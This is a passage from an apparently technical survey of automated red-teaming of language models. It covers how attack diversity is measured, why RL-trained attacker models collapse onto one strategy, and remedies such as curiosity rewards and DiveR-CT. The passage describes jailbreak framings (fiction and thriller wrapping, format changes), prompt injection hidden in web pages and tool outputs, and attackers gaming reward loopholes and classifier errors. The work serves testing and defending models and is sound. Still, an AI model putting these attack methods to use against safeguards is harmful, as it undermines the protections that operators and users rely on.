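It equals *n* when the items have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical. If similarity is 1 for attacks that share a strategy and 0 for all others, the eigenvalues are the strategy shares, and the 90/5/5 set again scores 1.5. Similarities computed from embeddings can also fall between 0 and 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the formula to a family of scores that weight rare and common items differently.

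Friedman and Dieng's objection to average distance is that it flattens out as variety grows. For large sets split evenly among unrelated groups, going from two groups to four to eight moves the average from 0.50 to 0.75 to 0.88, while the Vendi score goes from 2 to 4 to 8. The two measures can even rank the same sets in opposite orders, as in this example with four attacks in each set:

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
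|---|---|---|
| A: two unrelated attacks, each sent twice | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| B: four different attacks, every pair with similarity 0.4 | 0.60 | 3.3 |

In set A, four of the six pairs have distance 1 and the two duplicate pairs have distance 0, so the average is 0.67. Set A's eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. In set B, every pair has distance 0.6, and the eigenvalues are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15. Average distance ranks set A higher, although half of it is duplicates and most testers would prefer set B.

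Song and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared attackers using two versions of one measure. By plain embedding distance across AdvBench's goals, the earlier attacker Jailbreak-R1 was more varied than their own CoFiBreak (0.41 to 0.37). When they removed the goals from the embeddings, CoFiBreak was more varied (0.36 to 0.19). They recommend the second version, and their similarity experiment supports that choice. But the second version favours CoFiBreak, because they trained it with a reward for distance after removing the goal.

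### What distorts the scores

Text length affects embedding distance. Among Tava's untrained attackers, the average distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. An attacker that learns to write longer messages may appear less varied even if it hasn't given up any strategy. In Tava's check, comparing pairs of similar length raised the final ADR by 0.07 to 0.09, so text length accounted for part of the decline.

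The embedding model determines what kind of difference is measured. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding meant to capture meaning, the average distances were almost identical, at 0.825 and 0.824. With one meant to capture style, they were 0.348 for the people and 0.089 for the models. An attack strategy is not quite a topic or a style, so a tester should first check that the embedding separates known strategies.

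Language models also make errors when they label attacks. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) had two people check automatic labels of each attack's goal. The labels matched each person's judgment between 54% and 65% of the time, and 71% of the time on attacks where the two people agreed. Strategies may well be harder to label than goals, since one attack can combine several. Song and colleagues make the labelling model quote the words that justify each label, then discard labels whose quotation doesn't appear in the attack. This catches invented quotations, but the model can still misread a real one. Tava assigns each attack to the nearest of seven descriptions using the same embedding model that computes ADR, so agreement between the two results is weak confirmation.

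Nonsense can also score high on measures of variety. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) shuffled the words within ordinary sentences. Diversity measured by self-BLEU rose from 80 to 97 on a scale of 0 to 100. Average embedding distance rose only from 27 to 28, but it reached 42 for grammatical sentences that made no sense. An attacker rewarded for variety can exploit this by producing gibberish.

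One reason to leave failed attacks out of a diversity measure is that this excludes most gibberish. When Song and colleagues stopped requiring attacks to be reasonably effective to earn a diversity reward, diversity rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success on the first attempt fell from 67% to 41%. *PLAGUE* (2025) measures variety only among successful attacks, while ADR includes all valid attacks, even those that fail. ADR can therefore describe what the attacker writes, but not how many different ways it has found to break the target.

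When only successes are counted, an attacker with 500 successes will usually show more strategies than one with 50 because its sample is larger. Song and colleagues correct for this with rarefaction, a method ecologists use to compare species counts from samples of different sizes. They put each attacker's successes in random order, count the distinct strategies among the first *x*, and average the counts over 80 orderings. For the same number of successes, CoFiBreak found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as the strongest earlier attacker.

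### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of five responses, some with five different meanings and some with one meaning in five phrasings. Other people then rated how varied the sets were. Across three writing tasks, the human ratings correlated with the intended variety at 0.63 to 0.85. The best embedding measure reached 0.59 to 0.77, and distinct-*n*, an *n*-gram measure, reached only 0.33 to 0.57. The *n*-gram measures did best on model-generated sets that differed only in the model's randomness setting. Tevet and Berant conclude that this setting mostly changes form rather than meaning.

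Zhang, Peng and Bollegala reached a similar result with GPT-4o as the main rater, after finding that it agreed with human annotators 80.6% of the time on a sample of 70 pairs of sets. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another. When both sets consisted of sensible sentences, self-BLEU correctly identified the more varied one in 67% to 74% of cases. When both consisted of shuffled or nonsensical text, it was right in only 28% to 40%, which is worse than chance. The embedding measures were right about 70% of the time or more on nearly all the comparisons.

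Some evidence is more favorable to word overlap. *Avoidance Decoding for Diverse Multi-Branch Story Generation* (2025) found that both *n*-gram and embedding measures correlated strongly with human ratings of stories. Text quality may explain the difference, since self-BLEU performed worst on broken sentences. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Tevet and Berant's raters gave low diversity scores to varied but badly written sets until they were told to ignore quality, and *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that its own raters may have had the same bias. In that study, a learned diversity score matched people's ranking of three story generators better than cosine distance did.

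Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding measures without using raters in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They built collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, changing the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were split among them and how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly by variety. They advise against mean pairwise distance, the most popular of the 21, and prefer Graph Entropy, followed by the Vendi score. Their advice counts against ADR, which is built from mean pairwise distance. But a tester may have only eight attacks per goal, and the choice of measure may matter less for small sets. On the sets of four sentences that Zhang, Peng and Bollegala used, average distance was at most four percentage points less accurate than the best Vendi score.

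These raters judged stories, replies and everyday sentences, not attacks, and Tava collected no human strategy labels. A tester who relies on one of these scores should have people sort a sample of the attacks by strategy and check that the score gives the same ranking.

### Comparing conversations

For attacks over many turns, the tester must also choose what to compare. *TROJail* (2025) compares messages from the same turn across conversations with the same goal. It takes the average distance between all the first messages, then between all the second messages, and so on, and averages the results over the turns. It halves each cosine distance so that the result lies between 0 and 1. Song and colleagues use this measure to compare attackers, so their scores can't be compared directly with ordinary cosine distances. The averages for later turns also include fewer conversations, because some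 have already ended.

*PLAGUE* embeds each whole dialogue as one text, which avoids lining up the turns. However, the embedding includes the target's replies, so the same attack repeated can look varied because the target answered it differently each time. Su and colleagues tested their measures only on single sentences and left longer texts as an open question.

Suppose an attacker tries to get the father's balance from the bank's assistant in two conversations. In one, the attacker moves from small talk to a claim of authority to an appeal to urgency, and in the other, the attacker makes the same moves in reverse. Compared turn by turn, the conversations differ at the first and last messages. As whole texts they are probably close, because they contain much the same material. Counting the strategies used would show no difference, because both conversations use the same three.

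In a gradual attack, each message prepares the next, so the most useful thing to compare is the sequence of strategies from turn to turn. Song and colleagues label every turn but reduce the labels to shares, which drops the order. For example, a five-turn conversation that uses one strategy in its first turn and another in the remaining four gets shares of 0.2 and 0.8. A tester can account for order by counting how many labels must change to turn one sequence into another. For the two bank conversations, two of the three labels must change. Some attackers write out a plan before they start, but the tester should label the conversation that took place, since the target's replies may have forced a change.

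### Which measures to report together

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes that researchers have said little about how well *n*-gram, embedding and model-rated measures agree, so no single score is safe to rely on. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) uses several measures that were chosen before data collection, which also stops researchers from picking the most favorable one afterwards.

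An evaluation can reasonably start by reporting the number of goals tested and the success rate on each. For each goal, it can also report the effective number of strategies among successful attacks, calculated at a matched number of successes, along with the formula, the list of labels and the result of a human check. A Vendi score for the attacks on each goal is a useful second measure that doesn't depend on labels, provided the report names the embedding model and gives the average text length. Self-BLEU is still useful for catching copied templates. For multi-turn attacks, the tester should label sequences of strategies and say whether the embeddings include the target's replies. A developer who is training an attacker can also add ADR, to see what was lost in training, and *Auto-RT*'s second round of attacks on the defended target.

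These figures also need error margins. The usual method, redrawing the sample many times with replacement, puts duplicates into the set and biases diversity scores downward, as *One Tool, One Taste?* points out. Tava redraws whole goals and keeps the eight attacks on each together, so no duplicates enter the comparisons within a goal. Developers who keep their attacks private, often with good reason, can still publish the strategy labels and the table of pairwise similarities, from which anyone could recompute the effective numbers, the average distances and the Vendi score.

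## Why trained attackers repeat themselves

An attacker trained only to succeed gains nothing from varying its attacks. Suppose that one strategy succeeds against a target 62% of the time and another 52%, and that the attacker uses the better one with probability *p*. Its expected success is

0.62*p* + 0.52(1 − *p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1. An even mix scores only 0.57. If the two strategies succeeded equally often, every mix would score the same, and nothing in the objective would favour keeping both.

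### What a KL penalty can hold back

Developers usually add a KL penalty, a training term that discourages the attacker from moving far from its starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(*π*/*π₀*) over the attacker's current output, where *π* is the probability the attacker now gives a message and *π₀* the probability the starting model gave it. With a reward *R* and a penalty of weight *β*, the attacker maximises

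E[*R*] − *β* · KL(*π* ‖ *π₀*),

and the best policy is

*π*′(*y*) ∝ *π₀*(*y*) · exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation, which takes one step for two strategies that start out equally likely. Setting the slope of the objective, 0.10 − *β* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], to zero gives odds of exp(0.10/*β*) in favour of the better strategy. At *β* = 0.1 the odds are *e*, or 2.7 to 1, so the weaker strategy keeps 27% of the attempts. At *β* = 0.005 they are *e*²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. Both values of *β* come from red-teaming experiments described below.

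The penalty in the second case is too small to offset the gain in success. Switching entirely to the better strategy raises expected success by 0.05 and incurs a penalty of *β* · ln 2, which is 0.069 at the larger weight but only 0.0035 at the smaller one.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective specifies a narrow result, so a better optimiser would only reach it more reliably. They also point out that if the starting model uses one strategy 99 times as often as another that earns the same reward, the best policy keeps that ratio whatever the value of *β*, so weakening the penalty does not make the rare strategy relatively more common. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the attacker, does not reliably help either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack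 a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical paper on the collapse of strategies, also finds that both directions fail.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning that every option the starting model could produce keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but a strategy with one chance in 485 million is too unlikely to turn up in testing. A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal mix exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case, when *β* is small, training tends towards a policy that repeats very few successful outputs, because a language model can easily learn such a policy.

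These odds describe an idealised attacker. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training recipe introduced earlier, usually includes the KL estimate in a form whose gradients are biased, so it does not optimise exactly this objective. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards when it computes the advantage. For rewards between 0 and 1, that standard deviation is at most one half, so the division at least doubles the reward relative to the penalty, according to *Plan-R1* (2025). For rewards of 0 or 1, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the attacker is in effect maximising 2 arcsin √*s* instead of the success rate *s*. In the example, this raises the odds at *β* = 0.1 from 2.7 to nearly 8. The formula is therefore a better guide to how steeply the outcome depends on *β* than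 to the share each strategy will get.

### How one strategy pulls ahead

The formula gives the end point of training, but the many small updates that lead there have a separate bias. When a fraction *s* of the attempts in a group succeeds, the GRPO advantage is √((1 − *s*)/*s*) for each success and −√(*s*/(1 − *s*)) for each failure. This follows from the analysis in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). With one success in 16 attempts, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26.

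The first trick that works on a difficult goal is therefore reinforced very strongly. When 15 of 16 attempts succeed, the numbers are reversed, with each success getting +0.26 and the one failure −3.9. If that failure was an attempt at something new, training strongly discourages it, even if the idea might have worked on another try.

Frequency adds to the imbalance. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that all successes in a group share the same advantage, so a strategy's total push is proportional to how often the attacker happened to use it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, express the effect as an equation for two outcomes *i* and *j*:

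d/d*t* ln(*pᵢ*/*pⱼ*) = *pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*,

where *p* is an outcome's probability and *a* is its reward minus the average reward. Suppose two strategies always succeed, the attacker uses them 30% and 20% of the time, and its other attempts all fail. Both strategies have *a* = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The logarithm of their ratio grows at a rate of 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, and the more common strategy pulls ahead although it is no better.

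Sinha and colleagues say complete collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. Their equation doesn't quite support that, because *a* falls to zero once every attempt succeeds, which stops the drift. Lochab and colleagues prove that training can stop equally well at any mix of outputs that always succeed. In practice, an attacker rarely succeeds every time, so the drift can continue for a long time after random variation creates the first imbalance. In a small simulation by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO settled on one arbitrary correct answer even though all the correct answers started out equally likely.

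A strategy that becomes rare enough also disappears from most of the training data. If the attacker uses it 1% of the time and writes 16 attacks per goal, it appears in only 15% of these groups of 16. In the other 85%, the attacker gets no signal that the strategy works. Lochab and colleagues studied training on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, but the sampling argument applies equally to attacks.

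### From one word to one genre

Perez and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2022 and added a KL penalty to stop the attacker from collapsing to a single question. They tried giving the penalty 30%, 35% and 40% of the total weight in the loss. At 30%, more than 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, but most of its questions contained the word "invisible". At 40%, its questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human adversaries.

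A penalty with a 30% share can still be weak, because the reward, −ln(1 − *r*), has no upper limit. Here *r* is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive. A question that raises *r* from 0.90 to 0.99 gains 2.3 in reward. In the idealised formula, with *β* = 0.3/0.7, that gain multiplies the question's odds by about 215. With a 40% share, the factor is about 32. The penalty's strength depends as much on the scale of the reward as on *β*.

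*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) describes AdvGRPO, which uses GRPO to train attackers either against a fixed target or alongside a defender. The best attacker, which could use up to five turns, succeeded against GPT-4.1 on about 90% of goals. The single-turn attacker, however, came to present almost every request as material for a thriller or crime novel. The KL weight was 0.1, which keeps a fair mix in the two-strategy example. But that example assumes a gap of only ten percentage points between the strategies, and with a larger gap the mix would collapse at that weight too.

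Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two remedies meant to maintain the attacker's entropy, which measures how uncertain each next token is. Tokens are the word fragments a language model writes one at a time. The first remedy adds a bonus for entropy over the opening five tokens. It lowered self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 and raised the average embedding distance from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. With a slightly larger bonus, the attacks became incoherent. The second remedy rebalances each update to keep entropy steady. It did not change the success rate or the embedding distance.

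The researchers read samples of the attacks and found that, with the bonus, the attacker used documentaries, screenplays and training courses as well as novels. It still placed each harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. Token entropy measures how uncertain the attacker is about each next token, so it can be high even when the attacker keeps using the same strategy. The researchers published no count of strategies, so this finding rests on their reading of the samples.

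The researchers attribute the repetition to the reward, which favours any framing that works and gives the attacker no incentive to try others. Their training set-up may also have caused some of the repetition, because they used a single set of instructions and based part of the reward on following the strategy in it. They did not test whether using several sets would have kept the attacker more varied.

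### Tracing the cause

In two studies of the problem published in November 2026, Tava left strategies out of the attacker's instructions and rewarded only success. In the first study, the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 goals per iteration, and the defender trained on the successful ones after every second iteration. The KL weight was 0.005. After 24 attacker updates, attack diversity retention (ADR), the share of its original spread that the attacker kept, was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. First-attempt success rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

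In two of the runs, variety increased before it declined, with ADR reaching 1.41 after one update and 1.66 after two, so an early check there would have missed the decline. Hypothetical and fictional framing grew from 14% of successful attacks in the first three iterations to 63% in the last three. Its share at the end was 79% in one run and 32% in another, though their ADR was almost the same. Tava decided to stop after seeing interim results, which can make the reported margins of error too narrow.

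In the second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the point in training where the narrowing begins. Tava compared three runs that started from the same models and random seed. One repeated the original co-training, one kept the defender frozen, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The success rates below are shares of all attacks on 26 separate goals, scored against the original defender.

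| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Success at iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Success at iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava considered six possible causes. One was that as the defender learns to refuse more attacks, the attacker might have fewer left that work. The frozen-defender run counts against this, because its attacks narrowed sooner and ended at about the same level of variety. Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. Attacks resembling earlier successes had the same lead after a defender update as before one, which suggests that the delay did not come from the defender refusing whichever attacks the attacker was using most. Each update was only about 12 steps, and heavier defender training might have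 a larger effect.

Tava ruled out the limit on training data as the cause of the repetition. The attacker learned from at most 512 attacks per iteration, but these were chosen at random and were as varied as the attacks left out. A few extremely large updates cannot be the main cause either, because the half-rate run had none during its first 19 iterations and still lost about 30% of its spread by the end. They may, however, have made the frozen-defender run start losing spread earlier.

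Much of the benefit the table shows from halving the learning rate came from learning less. At checkpoints where 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, the half-rate run had an average ADR of 0.75, compared with 0.93 for the co-trained run and 0.68 for the frozen-defender run. Only a few checkpoints fell in that range.

The remaining evidence suggests that the reward causes the repetition. From the first iteration, successful attacks were closer to one another than the full pool of attacks on the same goals, with an average distance 70% to 93% of the pool's. In the first study's data, successful attacks were also closer together at all 72 updates. A random subset has the same average distance as the whole pool, so the smaller number of successes doesn't explain the difference. The target is vulnerable to a narrower group of attacks, and training then makes the attacker more likely to produce attacks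 from that group.

During the first 12 iterations, an attack was also 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded. The advantage was about the same in all three runs, including the one with a frozen defender, so some kinds of attack evidently work better whether or not the defender is learning. The cause could be a real weakness in the defender or a bias in the judge, and Tava did not have people check the judge's decisions.

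The narrowing is clearest in the attacker's opening words. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in at most 16% of training attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% by the last four iterations. During iterations 19 to 24, attacks with that opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. The two-strategy example uses these same rates, and there the formula would give the weaker strategy almost no share of the attacks. The opening's share of about 85% suggests that the attacker was still moving toward that outcome, although the two rates also changed during training.

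The advantages changed in the order that the GRPO arithmetic would suggest. In iterations 9 to 14, attacks with the common opening had positive average advantages, so training promoted that opening. By iterations 17 to 21, their average was near zero and the average for attacks with other openings was clearly negative, so training pushed those openings down even though they still worked about half the time.

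### When the measures disagree

Tava measured shared wording by comparing the three-word sequences in attacks on the same goal. The average distance stayed near 0.95, out of a maximum of 1, throughout all three runs, even though the average embedding distance in the co-trained run fell from 0.211 to 0.109 over the same period.

The wording measure missed the change because attacks can begin the same way and follow the same plan while sharing few three-word runs. Two 60-word attacks contain 58 such runs each. If they share only a four-word opening, they have two runs in common out of 114 distinct runs, for a distance of about 0.98.

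Counting strategies can also overstate variety. In one run from the first study, the attacker spread its attempts more evenly over the strategies. The concentration of strategy labels fell from 0.400 to 0.277, which means the effective number of strategies rose from 2.5 to 3.6. But attacks with the same goal and the same label became more alike, and the average distance between them fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

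Attacks also grew longer during training. Adjusting for length raised the final ADR to 0.68 in the co-trained run, 0.57 in the frozen-defender run and 0.84 in the half-rate run. This adjustment removes roughly half of the decline in the half-rate run but leaves most of it in the other two. Tava used only one embedding model, so it is uncertain how much of the remaining decline reflects a loss of strategies.

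### How far the evidence goes

The comparison between the three runs is fragile because each has only one seed. The co-trained and frozen-defender runs had identical settings for the first two iterations, before any defender update, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16. Tava specified only the results up to iteration 12 in advance, so the similar end points at iteration 24 are exploratory. They do fit the first study, where three seeds finished close together.

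No experiment yet shows that the reward causes the narrowing. Tava never changed the reward, and did not measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely. If training amplifies whatever succeeds, a strategy over-represented among successes should gain share in the next iteration. The correlation between over-representation and gain in share was close to zero in the first study's data (0.15, 0.09 and −0.01), which counts against this simple account, but it was higher in the three later runs (0.30 to 0.65). The experiments are consistent with the mathematical explanation of why collapse should happen, but they do not prove it.

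Both of Tava's studies used single-turn attacks, one attacker model, one defender model and one judge. Multi-turn attackers may behave differently. Attackers trained against several defenders at once, as OpenAI's GPT-Red was, may also behave differently, because the attack that works best on one defender may not work best on the whole group.

### Repetition without training

An attacker that only follows instructions, with no training of its own, can also be repetitive, but for different reasons, including the habits of its underlying model. Before any training, Tava's attacker succeeded only 20 times in three sets of 208 attacks, and 13 of those successes asked for the forbidden content in another format, such as a summary or a list. The goal also made little difference to what it wrote, since attacks on different goals were only about 10% further apart than attacks on the same goal (0.232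 against 0.211).

Perez and colleagues identify this as a limit of their own method. A model that has learned biases from its training text writes more about some groups and topics than others, so its tests cover them unevenly. To compensate, the team generated hundreds of thousands of questions so that even unlikely topics would appear, and advised testers to write separate prompts for the topics they care about. Generating more questions helps only with topics the model raises occasionally, and it is inefficient because most of the extra questions go to topics already covered.

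Fixed templates restrict an attacker more directly. Perez and colleagues generated all half a million of their first questions from a one-line prompt, so random sampling was the only source of variety. A longer template that lists strategies gives the attacker more to work with, but the test may then cover only those strategies. For example, the test built from 2,255 risk descriptors used six styles of questioning, and its design did not provide for others.

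An attacker tends to copy the examples in its prompt. Perez and colleagues tested this by adding five earlier questions to the prompt, chosen with probability proportional to exp(*r*/0.1), where *r* is again the judge's probability of an offensive reply. This formula has the same form as the one for the KL-penalised attacker. It made a question with *r* = 0.9 about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with *r* = 0.1. The new questions still drew more offensive replies and were about as varied as before, at least in wording. The examples came from a pool of half a million and changed with every new question, which probably protected the variety, and a tester who pastes the same five successes into every prompt lacks that protection. Fine-tuning the model on the successful questions instead gave a similar success rate with less variety.

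Before training, this kind of repetition does not increase over time, because the attacker's probabilities stay the same however many attacks it writes. Once training begins, those habits become the *π₀* in the formula, and a strategy the model almost never uses may never be sampled often enough to become more common. Training can still replace a habit with a strategy that works better. In the first three iterations of Tava's first study, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of the attacks but 10% to 18% of the successes, and by the last three it made up 41% to 74% of the attacks. Changing the format, originally the attacker's most common strategy, had fallen to 16% of successes.

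## Changing the training objective to keep attacks varied

Since 2024, researchers have tried three ways of changing the training objective so that attackers stop repeating themselves. Some reward the attacker for novelty. Others give it many separate goals and reward it for changing its approach between attempts. A third group trains it to sample attacks in proportion to their reward instead of maximising the reward. Most of the experiments date from 2024 and used targets such as GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their success rates show how the methods compared at the time but are weak evidence of how easily current models fail.

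### Paying for novelty

Curiosity-driven red teaming adds a reward for attacks unlike those the attacker has already written. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker to maximise

E[*R* − *β* · KL − *λ*₀ ln *π*(*x*) + *λ*₁*B*₁(*x*) + *λ*₂*B*₂(*x*)],

where *R* is the judge's score and *β* · KL is the usual KL penalty. The term with *λ*₀ is an entropy bonus. *B*₁ is the attack's self-BLEU score against every earlier attack in the training run, with the sign reversed, and *B*₂ does the same with the cosine similarity of embeddings.

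The novelty terms shrink when the attacker repeats itself, because they depend on its past attacks. The entropy bonus does not, so an attacker that picks at random among ten old attacks can have high entropy without finding a new one. When Hong and colleagues tested the terms separately, the entropy bonus slightly raised embedding distance but did not improve word overlap, while the self-BLEU reward improved both. Raising the attacker's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 helped less than the novelty rewards did, and no KL weight they tried made the attacks both varied and successful.

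Their attacker was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. Against two instruction-following models without much safety training, the novelty rewards produced more successful attacks and more varied ones, probably because exploration helped the attacker find failures. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained heavily to avoid toxic replies, the attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labeled toxic.

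Some of those 196 look more like classifier errors. In one published example, the attacker asked what a child can do for a parent, the target replied that a child cannot do anything for a parent, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 85%. In another, the target denied that college football is a real activity, and the classifier gave the reply 51%. Both replies are wrong, but few operators would call them toxic. A novelty reward makes this problem worse because it also rewards the attacker for each new kind of classifier error it finds.

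Later tests of the curiosity reward gave very different results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, used it against Llama-2-7b-chat with another classifier, Llama Guard, and found no successful attacks. Beutel and colleagues measured an average success rate of 69% against GPT-4 Turbo over three runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points, and the attacks looked fairly similar to a human reader. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, measured a 37% success rate against a small Qwen model, but the successful attacks fell into only about four groups.

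The weights may explain some of this. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are too large, the attacker gains novelty but succeeds less often, and if they are too small, it collapses as before. The right balance depends on how hard the target is to break. Hong and colleagues used the same weights throughout, but suggested adjusting them automatically.

### Treating success as a threshold

Automatic adjustment is the main idea of Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *DiveR-CT*. They argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply scored 0.96 for toxicity over one scored 0.83. Both are failures, the classifier is imperfect, and chasing the higher score narrows the search. Their attacker therefore maximises the novelty rewards, along with the KL and entropy terms, subject to a minimum average score *d* and a limit on gibberish. In training, the minimum becomes an extra term,

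*λ* · (average score − *d*),

whose weight changes as training goes on. While the average is below *d*, *λ* rises and success counts for more. Once the average is above *d*, *λ* falls, and the attacker can put its effort into novelty.

The requirement applies to the average, so individual attacks can still fail. Against a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to follow instructions, thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave success rates of 87%, 69% and 49%.

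Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward. DiveR-CT compares each attack with its 16 nearest neighbours among past attacks, because an average over the whole history responds less to repetition as the history grows. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 attacks and finds a new one whose similarity to each of them is 0.2. Once the history also contains 16 copies of that attack, its average similarity to the history has risen only from 0.20 to 0.21, so a seventeenth copy would still earn almost the full reward under the old method. Under DiveR-CT, the 16 nearest neighbours are all copies, so their average similarity is 1 and the seventeenth copy earns the lowest possible novelty reward.

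To compare the methods fairly, Zhao and colleagues tuned the curiosity reward until the two methods had similar success rates. At 87% success, DiveR-CT's word-overlap diversity was 0.75 against 0.57, and its Vendi score, scaled here to a maximum of 1, was 0.110 against 0.076. Its mean embedding distance was only slightly higher, at 0.378 against 0.360, and this difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. Lowering the threshold also did little to vary the attacks' meaning. DiveR-CT's mean distance rose only from 0.378 to 0.402 as its success rate fell from 87% to 49%.

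Adding the nearest-neighbour reward to the curiosity method narrowed its gap with DiveR-CT. Within DiveR-CT, however, comparing attacks with the whole history gave a higher mean distance than comparing them with 16 neighbours (0.411 against 0.391), but a slightly lower Vendi score. The attacker did best on whichever measure its reward most resembled, so testers should judge variety by a measure not used in training.

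Success should also be measured with a classifier that was not used in training. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks this way, the attacker trained on success alone did much worse, which suggests that it had learned the first classifier's peculiarities. DiveR-CT kept more of its success. The choice of training classifier also limits what an attacker can find, because a novelty reward cannot lead it to failures that the classifier does not count. When they trained against Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm than their original classifier, DiveR-CT found cybersecurity attacks that had not appeared before.

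The threshold was most useful against harder targets. With the curiosity reward at its default weights, attacks on Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B stayed varied but lost most of their success. DiveR-CT's attacks succeeded more often and were more varied against both models, though Zhao and colleagues chose its threshold to match the success rate of the attacker trained on success alone.

### Many goals, and several attempts at each

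The attackers in these two methods choose which failures to aim for, so they can make their attacks novel by changing the subject. Beutel and colleagues separate choosing a goal from choosing an approach. An LLM writes the goals and their criteria, as in the railway example, or extracts them from a collection of attacks written by people. The attacker receives one goal at a time, with a sample attack that usually doesn't work, and has to find ones that work.

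In training it gets five attempts per goal. After each one, a message tells it whether it succeeded and asks for something different. The first attempt earns reward partly for resembling the sample attack, which keeps attacks on different goals from converging. Each later attempt earns

*R*ₐᵢᵥ = 1 − max sim(style(*pₜ*), style(*p*)),

where *p* is the new attack and the maximum runs over the earlier attempts *pₜ* at the same goal. To compute style, Beutel and colleagues take the embeddings of all the sample attacks in the batch and find the space they span. They then subtract from each new attack's embedding the part that lies in that space. What remains should reflect the attack's tactics more than its subject.

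The rewards for success, resemblance, difference and length are multiplied together so that the attacker cannot make up for repeating itself by succeeding more often. For example, an attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but its product is 0.09 rather than 0.25. The length reward is included because the attacker had learned to make attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

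Beutel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 Turbo, with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5. For prompt injection, they trained the attackers on instructions hidden in web pages and tested them on 1,102 new goals with instructions hidden in the output of software tools. The untrained attacker succeeded 2% of the time. The success rate was 32% after training with one attempt per goal, 42% with five attempts, and 35% with the style measure added. Style distance was 0.56 with one attempt, 0.50 with five, and 0.62 with the style measure added. Only the last is higher than with single-attempt training, and the difference is within the variation between runs.

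The differences in variety were clearer for jailbreaks. The table gives averages over ten attempts at each of 654 goals. OpenAI's moderation model determined whether an attack succeeded, and the last column shows how often the reply also met the goal's specific criterion.

| Training | Overall distance | Style distance | Success (moderation) | Success (stated goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% | not reported |
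| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% | 1% |
| Goals and sample attacks, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| The same, five attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
| Five attempts, with the style measure | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% | 3% |

The full method kept most of the success rate and had more than twice the style distance of the curiosity reward. But it met the stated goal only 3% of the time. The success reward was the average of the moderation score and the goal's own criterion, so an attack that ignored its goal could still earn half the maximum, and the attacker mostly learned to earn only that half. Multiplying the two scores, which Beutel and colleagues mention as an option, would have removed the loophole, though a reward that is nearly always close to zero is hard to learn from.

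For prompt injection, the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success, and this problem did not arise.

### A mixed result for a diversity term

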